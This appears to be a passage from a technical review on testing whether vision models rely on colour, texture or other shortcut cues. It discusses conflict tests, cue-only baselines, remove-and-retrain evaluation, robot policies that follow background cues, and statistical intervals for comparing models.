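The same objection applies less strongly to greyscale, and measuring the shift doesn't settle it. Singh and colleagues compared the histograms of the original and altered images using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For greyscale, the divergence was 0.04 for pets, 0.06 for STL-10, 0.09 for flowers and 0.10 for birds. Greyscale harmed performance most on flowers and birds, the two collections it also changed most. Colourful pictures lose more information when colour is removed, and their appearance also changes more, so the two explanations predict much the same drop.

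### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues answered the objection with a conflict test. They gave each object the texture of a different one, such as a cat with elephant skin. To do this they used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, as represented by a convolutional network's features. They made five images for every pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, 1,280 in all, and excluded pairings of matching categories when they calculated preferences for shape or texture.

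Ten people classified the images. Their instructions were neutral and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure was

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which ignores every answer that matched neither category. A share of 50% would mean no preference.

| Observer | Shape share (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
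| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

An image's strangeness alone should make a network commit more errors of every kind, but the calculation leaves those errors out and counts only choices between two cues in the same picture. This design is much better than the silhouettes and works on the same principle as the tests with reversed colours on digits.

It doesn't remove the problem completely. People and networks each gave neither the shape nor the texture answer for a substantial share of the images. Style transfer itself also makes pictures hard for a network to recognise. When Geirhos and colleagues used a faster version of the technique to repaint ImageNet photographs in the style of random paintings, an ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of them, compared with 92.9% of the originals. If repainting disturbs outlines more than it disturbs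 patterns, it would lower the share of shape answers.

Geirhos and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, people told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as people given neutral instructions had, and people told to ignore shape still showed a substantial preference for it, so the neutral wording can't have produced people's preference for shape. In the second, they made the conflict images by cutting a piece of texture to the outline of an object instead of using style transfer. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, so some of the original effect may depend on how the images were made.

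The repainted photographs also served as training data. Each had the style of a random painting, so texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape share of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The architecture can evidently learn to use shape, and its preference for texture comes from its usual training images.

ImageNet photographs contain a lot of small-scale information. A modified network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and ignores how they are arranged, had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. When it was trained and tested on the repainted photographs, the figure was 10.0%. This network is close to a cue-only baseline for local detail, and its accuracy on the original photographs explains why a network trained on ImageNet has little need to learn whole outlines.

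Unlike the colour changes for birds, this treatment did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs when the training set also included them. A network trained on both treated and ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones, scored 76.7% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

### The case against texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion and first criticise the conflict images. Along with texture, style transfer copied the second picture's colours and pieces of its shapes, such as parts of contours. Elephant skin is grey, so an "elephant" answer could partly be a response to colour. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may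 have nudged them towards shape.

The complaint about the background is strong, and it is consistent with the weaker preference for texture when the pattern stayed inside the outline. The complaint about the icons is less convincing as an explanation of the whole human result, since people still favoured shape when instructed not to.

Their broader argument is that a conflict test measures which cue wins, which is not the same as how much a network needs each cue. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured

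relative accuracy = accuracy on stripped images / accuracy on originals

They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph and chose from written category names. The table shows results for people and six of the 12 networks.

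| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle (%) | 6 × 6 shuffle (%) | Smoothed texture (%) | Greyscale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
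| CLIP (trained on captioned pictures) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Colour mattered least for most of the networks. All 12 kept at least 85.9% of their accuracy in greyscale. The basic ResNet-50 lost 7.6%, similar to the loss the 2017 study found with older networks. The 6 by 6 shuffle did the most damage to every network's accuracy, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Better training more than doubled the score of the same ResNet-50 design on the 6 by 6 shuffle, so the design alone doesn't determine this reliance.

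One reason to doubt the comparison between shape and texture is that the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The two measures aren't on a common scale, but a network could easily lose more performance from the shuffle just because the shuffle removed more.

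Distribution shift also affects this test, because the networks had never trained on shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues tested one source of this shift by drawing the seams of a shuffled picture over the intact original. With a 4 by 4 grid, these lines alone lowered the score of the modern ResNet-50 to 87.0%, and real shuffling lowered it to 83.7%, so the lines could account for most of the loss. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the lines and 6.9% with the shuffle. The seams don't explain all of the loss, as the researchers say, but they explain more of it than the headline figures suggest.

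A smaller problem is that a network's answer counted only if its probability was above 0.5. Unfamiliar pictures tend to lower that probability even when the network's best guess is right. Counting the best guess whatever its probability raised the basic ResNet-50's score on the 6 by 6 shuffle from 27.6% to 36.1%, but the order of the cues stayed the same.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles do. A network may classify an image by the elephant skin when skin and outline conflict, and still recognise a cat from its outline when smoothing has blurred the fur. If two cues usually give the same answer, removing either one reduces accuracy only slightly, as with the leaf photographs. The conflict test shows which cue dominates, and Burgert and colleagues show how accurate the network remains without it. Neither result supports the idea that networks recognise everyday objects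 mainly by colour. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted both shape and texture, leaving only colour, the network lost almost all its accuracy.

Tests with easy categories may again overstate how well the networks perform. On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a basic ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, compared with 79.5% in the 16-category test. Smoothing reduced accuracy more than greyscale did in 77.6% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually heavily on colour include sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots. This is surprising because people rely on colour more for natural objects, such as fruit, than for manufactured ones, and Singh and colleagues had wondered whether networks do too.

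Medical images gave different results. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of five medical collections. Testing on greyscale images substantially lowered accuracy on all but one collection, a set of chest X-rays that were already grey. Accuracy also fell noticeably on satellite and aerial photographs. These drops from removing colour only at test time don't show that the tasks require colour, since a network retrained on greyscale images of colon tissue lost just 1.5 points.

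### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. It combines a vision encoder, which turns the picture into internal features, with a language model, which has knowledge learned from text. Colour tests are harder to interpret for these models because they may answer from that knowledge instead of the picture.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how greyscale affected three fairly small open models' answers to 42,078 questions from 12 general benchmarks. They also asked the questions without pictures.

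| Model | Colour (%) | Greyscale (%) | No picture (%) | Answers unchanged in greyscale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 65.0 | 61.1 | 34.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 68.1 | 63.7 | 37.8 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7 billion parameters | 54.7 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 89.6 |

The loss of 3 to 4 points looks similar to the early result for object networks, but part of the score here did not depend on the picture. For the smaller Qwen model, the picture added 30.2 points to the text-only score, and greyscale removed 3.9 of those, or about 13%. The share was about 14% for the other two models. Some questions mention colours, so part of this loss is unavoidable.

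The drop in accuracy also understates how many answers changed. The smaller Qwen model gave a different answer to about a fifth of the questions in greyscale, although its accuracy fell by less than four points. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or been newly correct answers that offset newly wrong ones.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on questions where colour matters. It tested 32 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. For ten tasks, it compared accuracy on colour and greyscale versions of the same pictures. Greyscale lowered the scores on most tasks, which is unsurprising for questions where colour is the intended signal, such as what colour something is or how many green objects there are.

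Most models did better without colour on questions about optical illusions and about camouflaged animals and objects, such as how many seahorses are hiding in a picture. Colour misleads people in such pictures too. On a third task, reading numbers made of coloured dots, about half of the models improved and half got worse. The third task is probably weak evidence about the role of colour, because most of the open models scored below 30% on its multiple-choice questions even with colour, and a model that is mostly guessing has no skill to lose when the pictures turn grey.

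Recolouring gives a cleaner test, because Liang and colleagues applied it to questions whose answers don't depend on colour. They took 493 pictures and shifted the hues by 90, 180 or 270 degrees around the colour wheel in the whole picture, in the object the question asks about, or in the largest region unrelated to the question. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly on the original picture and all nine recoloured versions.

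| Model | Correct on all versions (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV, 0.5 billion parameters | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, told to reason step by step | 73.6 |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion parameters | 86.2 |

Liang and colleagues take GPT-4o's 46.2% as a sign that it is very sensitive to colour changes, but the scoring rule makes this less certain. Even if colour had no effect on a model, and it answered each version correctly 92.6% of the time with independent errors, it would get all ten right only about 46% of the time. Errors on nearly identical pictures are related, so this calculation overstates the problem, but a low score can still come from general unreliability. The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is consistent with that explanation, since the instruction doesn't change the colours. Comparing each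 model's accuracy on the originals with its average accuracy on the recoloured versions would separate colour sensitivity from general unreliability.

### Guessing the colour of a grey banana

A model may be able to work out an object's original colour from a greyscale image. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, tested this with pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with a usual colour. They ran the pictures through existing vision encoders and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the usual colour from the encoders' features. They tested the probe only on kinds of object that were not in its training set, so it couldn't rely on memorising that bananas are yellow.

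With one encoder, DINOv2-B, the probe correctly predicted the colour of 77.0% of objects from colour pictures and 48.6% from greyscale ones. Always predicting the most common colour would score 14.0%. Some of the greyscale score came from brightness, because white objects tend to stay pale and black ones dark. Chen and colleagues reduced this cue with histogram equalisation, which spreads each picture's grey levels over the same range, and the score fell to 43.8%. Larger versions of the encoder did better, scoring up to 48.0% on equalised pictures.

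To explain the remaining score, the researchers took pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and converted these to equalised greyscale too. A probe could not recover the wrong colour, but it predicted the object's usual colour, such as red for the strawberry, with accuracy well above that of always guessing the most common colour. The information therefore came from the object and not from traces of colour left in the greyscale image. Objects that look alike often share a colour, as lemons and other yellow fruit do, so a probe can make a reasonable guess about a new object.

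A probe shows only that the information is present, and a vision-language model might not use it. But such models do rely on what is usual. Zhou and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model 197 pairs of pictures, each an original and a copy edited to change the number of something, such as an ostrich's legs from two to three. The model counted correctly in 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited pictures. The same reliance could lead a model to answer "yellow" for a grey banana, and a greyscale test would count that as correct. A blue banana would expose the guess, because the correct answer would then be "blue".

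## Comparing the tests and reading a change in accuracy

Researchers removed different things from these images, and some tested an existing network while others trained a new one. A 40-point drop in accuracy in one study and a one-point drop in another may therefore not be comparable.

| Case | Suspected cue | Information removed or changed | Retrained? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
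| Coloured digits, reversed | Planted colour | Colour points to the wrong class | No | The ordinary network mostly follows colour |
| Coloured digits, greyscale | Planted colour | All colour | Yes | A network can learn the task from shape |
| Papyrus fragments | Fibres and shade of the page | Background, by binarising | Yes | High retrieval scores came mostly from matching pages |
| Colon tissue, histogram | Stain and image processing | Everything except colour counts | Yes | Colour alone can identify most patches |
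| Colon tissue, greyscale | Hue | Hue | Yes | Grey patches are enough for about 90% |
| Retinal vessel maps | Pigmentation | Colour, then brightness and width | Yes | The maps still contain information about race, from an unknown source |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patch | Patch cut out or pasted in | No | This network's diagnosis depends on the patch |
| Leaves, eight pixels | Background and lighting | Nearly the whole picture | Yes | The borders of the picture help to identify the class |
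| Leaves, greyscale or cut out | Colour or background | One of the two | Yes | A network can do without either one |
| Everyday objects | Colour | Hue | No | Networks need colour little for broad categories, much more for birds and flowers |
| Cat with elephant skin | Texture | Texture points to another class | No | Texture usually wins when it conflicts with shape |

As with the skin patches and the leaves, a result describes one particular network unless the network is retrained on the altered images, in which case it shows what those images contain.

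### One example, four tests

Suppose a collection has two equally common labels. Shape alone gives the right label for 70% of the images and colour alone for 90%, and their errors are independent. As with the coloured digits, the best strategy is to follow colour whenever the two disagree, because only colour is right on 27% of the images and only shape on 7%. The best possible score on full inputs is therefore 90%, the same as for colour alone.

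Now take a network that has learned to follow colour and ignore shape.

| Test | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, full inputs | The colour network | 90 |
| Cue-only baseline | A new model given only colour | 90 |
| Test-only stripping | The colour network, without colour | 50 |
| Retrained comparison | A new model trained without colour | 70 |
| Conflict test, every colour wrong | The colour network | 0 |

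Without colour, the network has no information it can use and is right half the time. The 40-point gap between 90% and 50% measures how much this network's accuracy depends on colour. The 20-point gap between 90% and 70% measures how much colour adds to the best accuracy possible from the rest of the image. The 40-point gap is relevant to an archive that wants to run its existing network on old grey scans, while the 20-point gap is relevant to one that is willing to train a new network and is deciding whether to pay for colour photography.

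In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici draw the same distinction for prediction models in general. They measure one model's reliance on a variable by shuffling that variable among the examples and dividing the new error by the old one. Shuffling colours would raise the colour network's error from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5. A network that used only shape would have a ratio of 1. Fisher and colleagues point out that the retrained comparison doesn't measure how much either model relies on the variable, because it involves two models.

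### Small retrained gaps

If shape's accuracy rises to 89% and colour's stays at 90%, the best full-input score is still 90%, because colour is still right slightly more often when the two disagree (9.9% of images against 8.9%). A model retrained without colour scores 89%, so the gap shrinks to one point. But the colour network hasn't changed, and it still falls to 50% on stripped images and to 0% in the conflict test.

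The retrained model learned shape because it had nothing else to learn from, so its 89% accuracy is not evidence that the original network learned shape. The small gaps between colour and greyscale accuracy for colon tissue and leaves were inconclusive for the same reason.

Training could also have produced a network that uses only shape and scores 89%. Fisher and colleagues recommend considering all models that predict almost equally well and reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them. Here, reliance on colour would range from 1 for the shape network to 5 for the colour network. Computing this range for real neural networks is still an open problem, but training several networks and running the same conflict test on each would at least sample it.

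A large gap in accuracy that remains after retraining without colour is stronger evidence. If no model can exceed 70% without colour, a network that scores 90% must use something that removing colour took away. But a retrained model's accuracy is only what one training procedure achieved. Poor training would widen the gap, and so would a colour-removing conversion that erased half the handwriting.

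### Drops without a shortcut

Test-only stripping has the opposite weakness, because a network can lose accuracy without having used colour as a cue. This can happen because of distribution shift, or because the model depends on a relation between variables that don't predict the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the second case. A model's prediction is the difference between two variables that are always equal and have nothing to do with the outcome. The difference is always zero, so the variables add no error. Shuffling one of them breaks the match, and the model's average squared error rises from 1 to 3.

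Similarly, a network might use colour to separate ink from fibres on a papyrus and then identify the scribe entirely by the letters. It would do worse on grey images even if every scribe used the same ink. A conflict test, in which the page has another scribe's ink colour, can distinguish this network from one that recognises the ink, because this network should still identify the right scribe.

### High and low cue-only scores

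The best evidence on how to read a cue-only baseline comes from language research. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. Models given only the hypothesis do surprisingly well, because the people who wrote the hypotheses favoured certain words for certain answers.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models given both the premise and the hypothesis also relied on the words of the hypothesis. Accuracy was 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. The researchers then rewrote the premise in 300 examples so that the right answer changed, which made the set a conflict test. They had picked examples that simpler models got right, so a model that ignored the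 premise would mostly have repeated its old answer and failed. The full model averaged about 73%, so it clearly used the premise, although its accuracy was only 42% for one of the six kinds of change.

The gap between the information available in a dataset and the information a model uses can be even wider. For *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026), a set of pictures with sarcastic and ordinary captions, a classifier trained on the captions alone scored 99.6%. Four vision-language models that also saw the pictures but were not trained on the task scored at most 74.2% when asked to tell sarcastic captions from mismatched ones. These models mostly failed to use the cues in the captions that the classifier had learned.

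A low score on a partial-input test doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with a pair of code words, one in each sentence, that reveal the answer every time when read together but give no help separately. Ink and papyrus colour could combine in the same way. Suppose scribe A uses red ink on pale papyrus and blue on dark, and scribe B does the reverse. Ink colour alone then gives 50% accuracy, as does papyrus colour, but together they identify the scribe without any handwriting. The paper also reports a milder case in real data, where adding one noun from the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%.

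### Remove-and-retrain

Researchers who study importance maps, which score each pixel by its influence on a network's answer, met the same choice between stripping and retraining. They used to test a map by blanking out its top-scoring pixels and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the blanks themselves might cause the fall. They proposed remove-and-retrain, usually shortened to ROAR:

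1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring pixels of each image, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each version.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map was at finding pixels that matter.

Their control experiment is the most useful part for colour tests. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and an existing network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on such images scored 63.53%. At most 13 of the 76 lost points can therefore reflect missing information, and the other 63 arose because the network had never trained on images with most pixels blanked out. Greyscale is a far milder change, but the result is still a good reason to distrust a drop in accuracy when colour is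 removed only at test time, unless other evidence supports it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) adds that removing parts of an input can skew predictions systematically, so it helps to check which classes a network chooses on images without colour as well as its accuracy.

Three standard kinds of map were no better than a random choice of pixels when judged by retraining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this test. The retrained network is not the one the map explains, and when features are redundant, accuracy may stay level until the last copy of the information is removed. A colour cue that also survives as grey level and stroke thickness would be redundant in this way.

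Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, think these limits are serious enough to explain the poor results for standard maps. A retrained network fits whatever information is left, including information the original network never used. Maps also give negative scores to features that favour a rival class. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those features in place, and the retrained network can learn from them.

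They suggest keeping the top-scoring pixels instead of removing them, then retraining only the network's final layer. Hooker and colleagues had tried keeping these pixels and retraining the whole network, but found that this distinguished poorly between good and bad maps. Freezing most of the network is still a good idea for colour tests. Researchers could freeze the feature layers of a network trained in colour and fit a new final layer to greyscale images. If accuracy recovered, the features would contain usable information about shape that the original final layer might have ignored.

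Two other proposals use fine-tuning instead of a separate network. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model to make the altered inputs less unfamiliar to it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains a language model to handle both complete and masked text, so that researchers can test one model on both. However, a model that learns to cope without a cue may come to rely on it less, in which case the result doesn't apply to a model trained in the ordinary way.

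### When the removed region gives away the class

Retraining also creates a new leak, because the network can learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task in which a network has to classify an object as being on the left or the right. A good importance map marks the object, and the experimenter blanks it out. A retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the blank, so accuracy stays high even though the object is gone.

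To measure how much masks alone reveal about an image's class, researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks, which record which pixels to remove but contain none of the photograph. Some masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The masks were made from a trained network's importance maps, so they carried much of the information that network had extracted from each picture.

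Their analysis uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the stripped image,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is everything the stripped image reveals about the class, which limits how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The last is what the mask would add beyond the stripped image. If every blank has the same colour, anyone can recover the mask from the stripped image, so the last term is zero and does not offset what the mask reveals by itself.

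The remedy is to fill in the removed pixels so that they are hard to detect. Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Previously, the maps ranked differently depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first, and the two rankings were unrelated (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Results with and without retraining also became so similar that the researchers dropped retraining, which cut computing time by about 99%. They call this version ROAD, for "remove and debias", and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses it to check for leakage.

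Even with better filling, the share of pixels removed is a poor measure of the information removed. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred importance maps before using them. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the maps' scores in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurred maps remove connected areas instead of scattered dots, which lowers accuracy much more. On photographs of birds, retrained networks scored 71.0% with a random half of the pixels missing but only 28.2% when a single rectangle covered half the picture.

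When a lesion or leaf is blacked out, the shape of the hole can still help a model predict the label. Greyscale conversion can't leak information this way because it leaves no hole. A block that covers the same area in every image also avoids the problem, since its shape doesn't differ between images.

### Robots that follow the background

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) use a conflict test to check whether a change in training has removed a shortcut. They study robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In training, each of two tasks always came with its own visual cue, so a policy could do well without using the instruction. On the real robot, for example, a purple cup belonged on the left and a green cup on the right.

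The test swaps the two tasks' cues. The researchers measure how often the robot completes the instructed task and how often it attempts the task originally paired with the cue. They call the second measure the shortcut rate.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that learns to predict the task from the policy's visual features, while training adjusts the visual layers to make that prediction harder. The method leaves the camera images unchanged. The cue also remains in the features, since simple classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from them. Gerigk and colleagues think that the visual trace of the task keeps shifting during training, which makes the instruction a more stable signal for the policy to follow.

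The table gives some of the results before and after scrubbing. Matched trials have the same pairs of task and cue as in training.

| Cue | Policy | Success, crossed (%) | Shortcut rate (%) | Success, matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulated) | π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| Camera angle (simulated) | π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| Camera angle (simulated) | SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
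| Background colour (simulated) | π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5 → 87.5 | 17.5 → 0 | 95 → 90 |
| Cup colour and a blue towel (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

With the camera-angle cue, SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials before scrubbing, but it never followed the cue, so its failures had some other cause. The low success rate alone would have suggested a shortcut. MiniVLA, another policy trained on the same demonstrations, followed the cue every time, so the training data alone don't determine whether a policy takes a shortcut.

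The gains are large, but the method is not yet dependable. One of the three training runs of π0.5 with the camera-angle cue kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. The researchers also chose the strength of scrubbing for each policy partly by its success on crossed trials, the same kind of test they report, which probably inflates the results. The real-robot figures come from one training run per condition, and every experiment had only two tasks.

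### A procedure for testing a colour cue

1. **Separate the sources.** Keep all images from one page, person or slide on the same side of the split. If several pages come from one document, or many slides from one hospital, split by document or hospital as well. In retrieval, remove everything from the query's own source before scoring.
2. **Run a cue-only baseline.** Average colours, a histogram or a few border pixels are enough to start with. Try suspected cues together as well as separately, and compare the score with that of always naming the most common class. A low score is no reason to skip the remaining steps.
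3. **Strip and retrain.** Use the same network design, the same training images and equal effort in tuning, and train each version several times. Test the full-input network on the stripped images too, since this costs almost nothing.
4. **Check that the intended signal survives.** Ask specialists to do the task on a sample of stripped images. If a palaeographer can no longer compare the letters, a fall in accuracy says little about colour. With cut-outs, check that diseased or faded parts haven't gone with the background.
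5. **Check that the cue does not survive.** Train a model to predict the cue, such as the original ink colour, from stripped images. Do this within a single label. If scribe A nearly always wrote in red, A's handwriting predicts red ink even when no trace of colour remains. Another check is to recolour one page in several inks, strip every copy and see whether the results are identical. If the stripping cut out a region, train a model on the outline of the region alone.
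6. **Run a conflict test.** Give images the colour of another class and count three kinds of answer: those that follow the intended signal, those that follow the cue and those that follow neither. As a control, recolour some images with a different example of their own class's colour. If accuracy falls there too, the editing is part of the problem.
7. **Compute paired intervals by page or person.** Compare the two models on the same images, and treat the page or the person as the unit.

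For the last step, take each test page and subtract one model's accuracy on its fragments from the other's. With n pages, an approximate 95% interval for the average difference is

d ± t × s/√n

where d is the mean of the page differences, s is their standard deviation and t is a constant slightly above 2 for 25 pages. If the mean difference is 4 points and the standard deviation is 10, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 8.1 points.

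Counting fragments instead of pages would make the result look far more certain. Fragments of one page tend to be right or wrong together, and N fragments in groups of m contain only about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between fragments of the same page. For 25 pages with 50 fragments each and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,250 fragments are worth about 80. An interval that ignored this would be about four times too narrow.

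Pairing the two models' results image by image usually narrows the interval for their difference in accuracy, because both models are tested on the same difficult images. Suppose two models score 90% and 88% on 1,000 independent images, and exactly one model is right on only 40 of them. The paired interval for the difference is 2 percentage points plus or minus 1.2. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of images would widen it to plus or minus 2.7, which includes zero.

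When there are few pages, or the score is a mean average precision, a bootstrap is often easier. The analyst draws pages at random with replacement, recomputes both models' scores on the same draw, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences between the two scores is the interval. The interval captures variation between pages but not between training runs, which can be just as large, as the runs of π0.5 show. Averaging several runs of each version reduces the effect of variation between runs, and drawing runs at random as well as pages includes that variation in the interval.

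An interval that contains zero is not evidence that colour made no difference. The interval from −0.1 to 8.1 is compatible with both no effect and a loss of eight points. Researchers who want to show that removing colour does no harm should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then collect enough pages to rule out a loss of that size.
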